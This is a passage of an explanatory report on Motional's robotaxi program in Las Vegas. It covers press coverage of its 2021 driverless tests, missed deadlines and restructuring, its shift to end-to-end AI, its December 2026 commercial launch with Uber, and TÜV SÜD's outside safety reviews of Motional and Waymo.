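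Even if there had been no deaths, Waymo's cars would have driven slightly too few miles to meet the test for deaths described above. Analysts also cautioned that the data come from mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Cars with a low crash rate can still handle particular situations badly. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, although Waymo said these caused no collisions or injuries.

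The insurance institute's human crash rate is also a fairer basis than deaths for judging Motional's early record. At 4.06 crashes per million miles, average drivers would have had about four crashes over the million miles for which Iagnemma reported no at-fault incidents. If they had caused half of those crashes, a fleet no safer than average would have had about a one-in-seven chance of causing none. Motional's result was therefore mildly encouraging, but this comparison doesn't account for differences between cities or for the crashes its safety drivers prevented. Motional had the data to publish a count of every crash and takeover, which would have been much more informative.

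## How did the press and industry respond, and what followed?

Most news reports repeated Motional's account of its driverless tests, but two technology reporters noted the tests' limits and raised doubts. Motional then missed its 2023 target for opening a driverless public service. In 2024 it lost a main investor and about 40% of its staff. It opened the service in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026, through Uber instead of Lyft. Waymo has since also hired TÜV SÜD, for a different kind of review.

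### Reports that repeated the release

The Hill's *Driverless cars successfully tested in Las Vegas*, published in February 2021, took nearly everything from Motional's press release. It repeated the 100,000 hours, the 1.5 million miles and the "first-of-its-kind endorsement", and added only a sentence about a California permit for the delivery company Nuro. It did not mention the safety steward, so readers could easily have assumed the cars were empty. It also called these the first cars tested in Las Vegas without a safety driver, although Yandex had already given driverless rides there.

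The *Roads & Bridges* headline, "First autonomous vehicles tested in Las Vegas without safety driver", had the same error. The magazine's account of the outside review kept Motional's praise for the reviewer's "extensive experience" but omitted TÜV SÜD's name, which readers needed to check the praise.

Reporters also differed in whether they attributed praise of TÜV SÜD. James (2021), in *Motional begins operating driverless vehicles on public roads*, called it "world-leading" without attribution, while Hawkins, writing for The Verge, quoted the phrase and attributed it to Motional.

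FreightWaves' *Motional moves to driverless vehicle testing* was more useful. It mentioned the steward and reported that Lyft was confident of using Motional's cars "on select routes by 2023", a more modest plan than the "multimarket service" in Motional's release. It also quoted Logan Green, then Lyft's chief executive, who had told investors on 9 February that he expected self-driving cars to speed up the move away from car ownership. Green said this about two weeks before Motional announced its tests, so he was not responding to them.

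FreightWaves overstated the endorsement when it wrote that TÜV SÜD had endorsed Motional's ability to "operate safely" with an empty driver's seat. TÜV SÜD had endorsed only test drives on defined routes with a steward on board.

### Limits and doubts

Hawkins gave the sharpest warning in November 2020, in *Hyundai-backed Motional to launch fully driverless cars in Las Vegas*. He called removing safety drivers on public roads "a huge risk" and pointed out that Nevada's rules were generally less strict than California's. A spokesperson told him that the driverless cars would not be used in the Lyft service. When the tests began, his second article listed their main restrictions: a steward, residential streets and daylight.

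Hawkins did not explain how large the risk was or who bore it. Crowe (2020), in *Motional fully driverless vehicle tests approved in Nevada*, cited the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car in Arizona as a reason for the industry's nervousness. The crash showed how much harm a self-driving car could do. It also showed that a human in the driver's seat was an unreliable safeguard, because the Uber had a safety driver behind the wheel.

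Crowe was the more sceptical of the two about Motional itself. He wrote that the public would not be riding in driverless cars "just yet" and that the tests would be a major milestone for the company "if it eventually pulls it off".

Hawkins also wrote that most companies had been extremely careful about removing the driver. Crowe likewise described most companies as extremely cautious and mocked Tesla as the exception. Their accounts weaken Iagnemma's suggestion that Motional had chosen a safer route than others. Hawkins did identify one difference, calling Motional "unique" for having sought an independent safety evaluation before its driverless tests.

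None of these articles in The Verge, The Robot Report, The Hill and FreightWaves quoted an independent safety researcher or a rival company. Nevada's officials had welcomed the application, and Lyft had a commercial interest in its success, so the coverage included little expert criticism of Motional's claims. An expert might have asked for the missing count of driverless miles.

### The driverless service due in 2023

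In November 2020, a Motional spokesperson told Hawkins that "driverless-ready" robotaxis would be available to partners in 2022. The company roughly kept that promise. Its new robotaxi, a version of Hyundai's electric Ioniq 5, began carrying Lyft passengers in Las Vegas in 2022 and joined Uber's network there that December under a ten-year agreement (Motional, 2022).

Employees still sat behind the wheel. In April 2022, Motional still planned to open its first driverless service with Lyft in Las Vegas and then expand to other cities. The Uber partnership had the same deadline. The two companies aimed to offer driverless rides to the public in 2023, according to InsideEVs' *Motional's Ioniq 5 Robotaxis Start Offering Uber Rides In Las Vegas*.

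In the 2026 edition of its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)*, Motional wrote that it launched "fully driverless rides" on Uber in 2023 for "preliminary, pre-selected riders". It described these as rides without an operator in the left seat, so an employee may have sat on the right, as one did in 2021. The Lyft rides ended in 2023 without becoming the driverless service that Iagnemma had promised.

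The pre-selected rides were still progress, because no member of the public had ridden in the driverless minivans of 2021. But a company that picks its passengers can choose people who will tolerate an awkward stop or a long detour, which a service open to the public cannot do.

Motional's ride totals also show how slowly the business grew. The company had given more than 100,000 public rides by late 2020. In March 2026, *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas*, by its new chief executive, Major (2026), put the total at more than 130,000. Both figures are rounded, but they suggest only about 30,000 further rides in more than five years. The increase may be even smaller, since the *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* gives 130,000 as the total for rides and deliveries together, and Motional had made thousands of meal deliveries for Uber Eats.

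### The restructuring of 2024

In 2024 Aptiv stopped funding Motional, and Motional paused its commercial operations and cut roughly 40% of its workforce. The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026) said the company had been left "fighting for its survival". The pause also disrupted a plan to begin commercial service in the United States in 2024 with robotaxis built at Hyundai's new Singapore factory.

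Iagnemma explained the change of course in a post called "A New Path for Motional", which the company summarised as an update on changes to its "technical and business strategy". In January 2022, he had said that the technology was proven to be possible and that the conversation had to turn to scale, but two years later the company was changing the technology as well as the business.

Aptiv's withdrawal explains the timing of the cuts, but it explains the missed launch less well, because the 2023 deadline had already passed when operations stopped. Money may have been tight before then, but a company with a service ready to open might have kept its investors more easily.

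Motional's later account of this period is much milder. The *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* lists the Uber pilot among "key milestones" and refers to "its conclusion in 2024".

Iagnemma was no longer in charge when the driverless service opened. Laura Major, who had been chief technology officer at the time of the Nevada announcement, succeeded him as president and chief executive. Motional made her responsible for developing its AI and launching the service in 2026.

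### A new way of driving

Under Major, Motional moved towards end-to-end AI. Its older, modular design used separate pieces of software to recognise objects, decide what to do and control the car. In an end-to-end design, EVMagz reported, one system learns from recorded driving how to turn sensor data into a planned movement.

With an end-to-end system, engineers need to write fewer rules by hand for each new city or situation, but mistakes can be harder to trace. If a modular car fails to slow for a cyclist, engineers can check whether the recognition software missed the cyclist or the planning software failed to respond to a correct warning, and then repair that part. In an end-to-end system, the two steps may not be separate enough to check one by one, and retraining to fix the mistake may change how the car behaves in other situations.

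Major acknowledged the difficulty, telling *ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International* that validation becomes more important as end-to-end development advances and that Motional was writing more detailed performance criteria and test scenarios. According to the *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)*, the company has also kept a separate emergency braking system, with its own sensors and hardware, running alongside the main system.

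In the same document, Motional said it puts every major software release through "15 years worth of simulated driving". That could mean about 200,000 miles, if it refers to an average American's driving, or more than 2.6 million, if it refers to a car moving day and night at 20 miles per hour. Either way, the test's value depends on how closely the simulated streets resemble real ones.

Motional also described a more demanding goal than before. In 2021 it aimed, at a minimum, to drive better than the average human, and it now wants the car's skill to match or exceed that of "a competent human driver". But its description of how it will demonstrate this skill gives no crash rate or other numerical threshold.

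Motional's main safety record dates from April 2022, when the company reported more than two million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents. The 2026 self-assessment repeats both figures, although Motional says the Ioniq 5 has driven more than a million test miles since 2022. The older total may be out of date, but a current count that included all crashes would have been more helpful to passengers deciding whether to ride.

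### The commercial launch

Motional returned to public service in stages. In January 2026, Hyundai's *How Motional's Robotaxi is Making Driverless Vehicles a Safe, Reliable and Accessible* (2026) gave the end of the year as the new deadline for a driverless service. Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Hyundai-Backed Motional Relaunch Robotaxi Service in Vegas* (2026) reported that Motional and Uber began offering rides in Las Vegas with a safety driver on 13 March, and that they expected to remove the drivers by the end of the year. Herger (2026) noted in *Motional Robotaxi Ride in Las Vegas* that the drivers were still there at the end of September.

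Motional met its deadline this time, opening its driverless commercial service on 2 December 2026, almost six years after the first driverless tests. Nam (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* that passengers book through Uber and pay the same fares as for ordinary rides. They cannot order a robotaxi directly, but they can change a setting to make a match more likely, and they can decline one if they prefer a human driver.

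Motional started the service with "a handful of vehicles", available from noon to 10 p.m. every day, according to Dnistran in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*. A spokesperson told him that the company aimed to have hundreds of robotaxis in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of 2026, which was four weeks away. That figure includes cars used for testing and development.

Conditions are much harder than in February 2021, when the minivans kept to residential streets in daylight. The cars now serve casino pick-up zones on the Strip as well as downtown. In early December the sun sets in Las Vegas at about half past four, so more than half of the operating hours are after dark. Motional has also planned for remote staff to direct a car to a new path when it meets something unusual, such as construction or a broken traffic signal. A car with nobody at the wheel may therefore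 still depend on human judgement at times.

Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, welcomed the launch as a chance for more people to try the technology. The next day, Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, compared his group with Tesla and Chinese carmakers and told reporters, "It is true that we are lagging behind." Nam reported that Chung blamed slow cooperation between hardware and software developers and expected to catch up in about two years.

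Motional faces competition in Las Vegas, where Waymo and Amazon's Zoox operate. In 2021, Motional could still present itself as one of the first companies in the world to go driverless. By early 2026, its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* counted ten American cities with driverless passenger services.

Coverage of the launch again included safety credentials that have little to do with the self-driving system. Nam listed the Ioniq 5's top ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the federal road safety regulator. These ratings reflect how well the car protects occupants in a crash, but they apply to the human-driven Ioniq 5. Chung does not expect the regulator and the research company J.D. Power to begin rating autonomous driving for another two to two and a half years.

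### Did others follow on outside review?

Iagnemma hoped in 2020 that others would follow Motional's lead, and the outside review was the most distinctive part of its approach for them to copy. Motional repeated it, announcing in April 2022 that TÜV SÜD would take part in a multi-year safety evaluation of the Ioniq 5 robotaxi, covering its safety architecture, functional safety and cybersecurity. A second review was necessary because the first had covered a different vehicle, and the later change of software added to the need.

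Before the commercial launch, Motional announced that it had completed a safety assessment and reviews by TÜV SÜD, Hyundai and Uber. Motional sensibly distinguished "independent" from "partner" reviews in its headline, since Hyundai is its majority owner and Uber sells the rides. The partners' reviews still have some value because a serious crash would be expensive for both companies, so they had reason to look for problems. But they also had reason to want the service open before the end of the year.

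Waymo is the clearest example of another company using outside review. EVMagz reported that TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme and remote assistance over several months. TÜV SÜD had already reviewed how Waymo prepares for encounters with police, firefighters and other emergency workers.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Motional's main claim in its own safety case is that its driving system is free of "unreasonable risk". It supports this with narrower claims about the company's management, the car's ability to cope with failures, and the car's driving skill.

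For example, one claim might be that the car can stop if its main computer fails. The evidence could be track tests in which engineers switched the computer off. An auditor can check that the tests took place, that they covered the software now in use, and that someone is responsible for repeating them after an update. If the software has changed and nobody has repeated the tests, the argument has a gap, even if the car would still stop.

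TÜV SÜD's first review of Motional was closer to a project inspection: its experts studied the design, test results and staff behind one fleet, then endorsed driverless testing under set conditions. For Waymo, they examined how the company develops and maintains its safety arguments, including its policies and whether staff follow them. They compared this work with the international standard ISO 15026-2 and with guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group in which Motional also takes part.

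The Waymo audit had an important advantage over the 2020 endorsement, because outsiders can read the standards and know what TÜV SÜD was looking for. But such an audit also examines the car less directly. ISO 15026-2 specifies what a safety argument must contain and how its parts should fit together, but not how safe a car has to be, so a company could meet it with a well-organised argument for a low safety target.

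TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's remote assistance was more concrete and included several days of on-site inspection. Waymo's remote staff give a car extra information in confusing situations, while its software stays in control. Remote assistance matters more once there is no steward in the car to press a stop button.

Motional and Waymo each claimed a first in independent safety review. Motional cited its endorsement for driving with an empty driver's seat, and Waymo said it was the first to complete independent audits of its safety case programme and remote assistance. Both claims can be true because they refer to different reviews. Motional has the better claim to have brought in an outside assessor before its first driverless tests on public roads, since Waymo had been driving without safety drivers for years before these audits.

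It is less clear whether Waymo was following Iagnemma's lead. Several years later it hired the same assessor, TÜV SÜD, whose Bijoy Bhaskaran spoke publicly for both projects. But Waymo chose a different type of review, based partly on industry guidance, and its growing public service gave it its own reasons to seek outside support. Motional may have helped make outside review respectable, but one large rival's use of it does not show that the industry adopted it.
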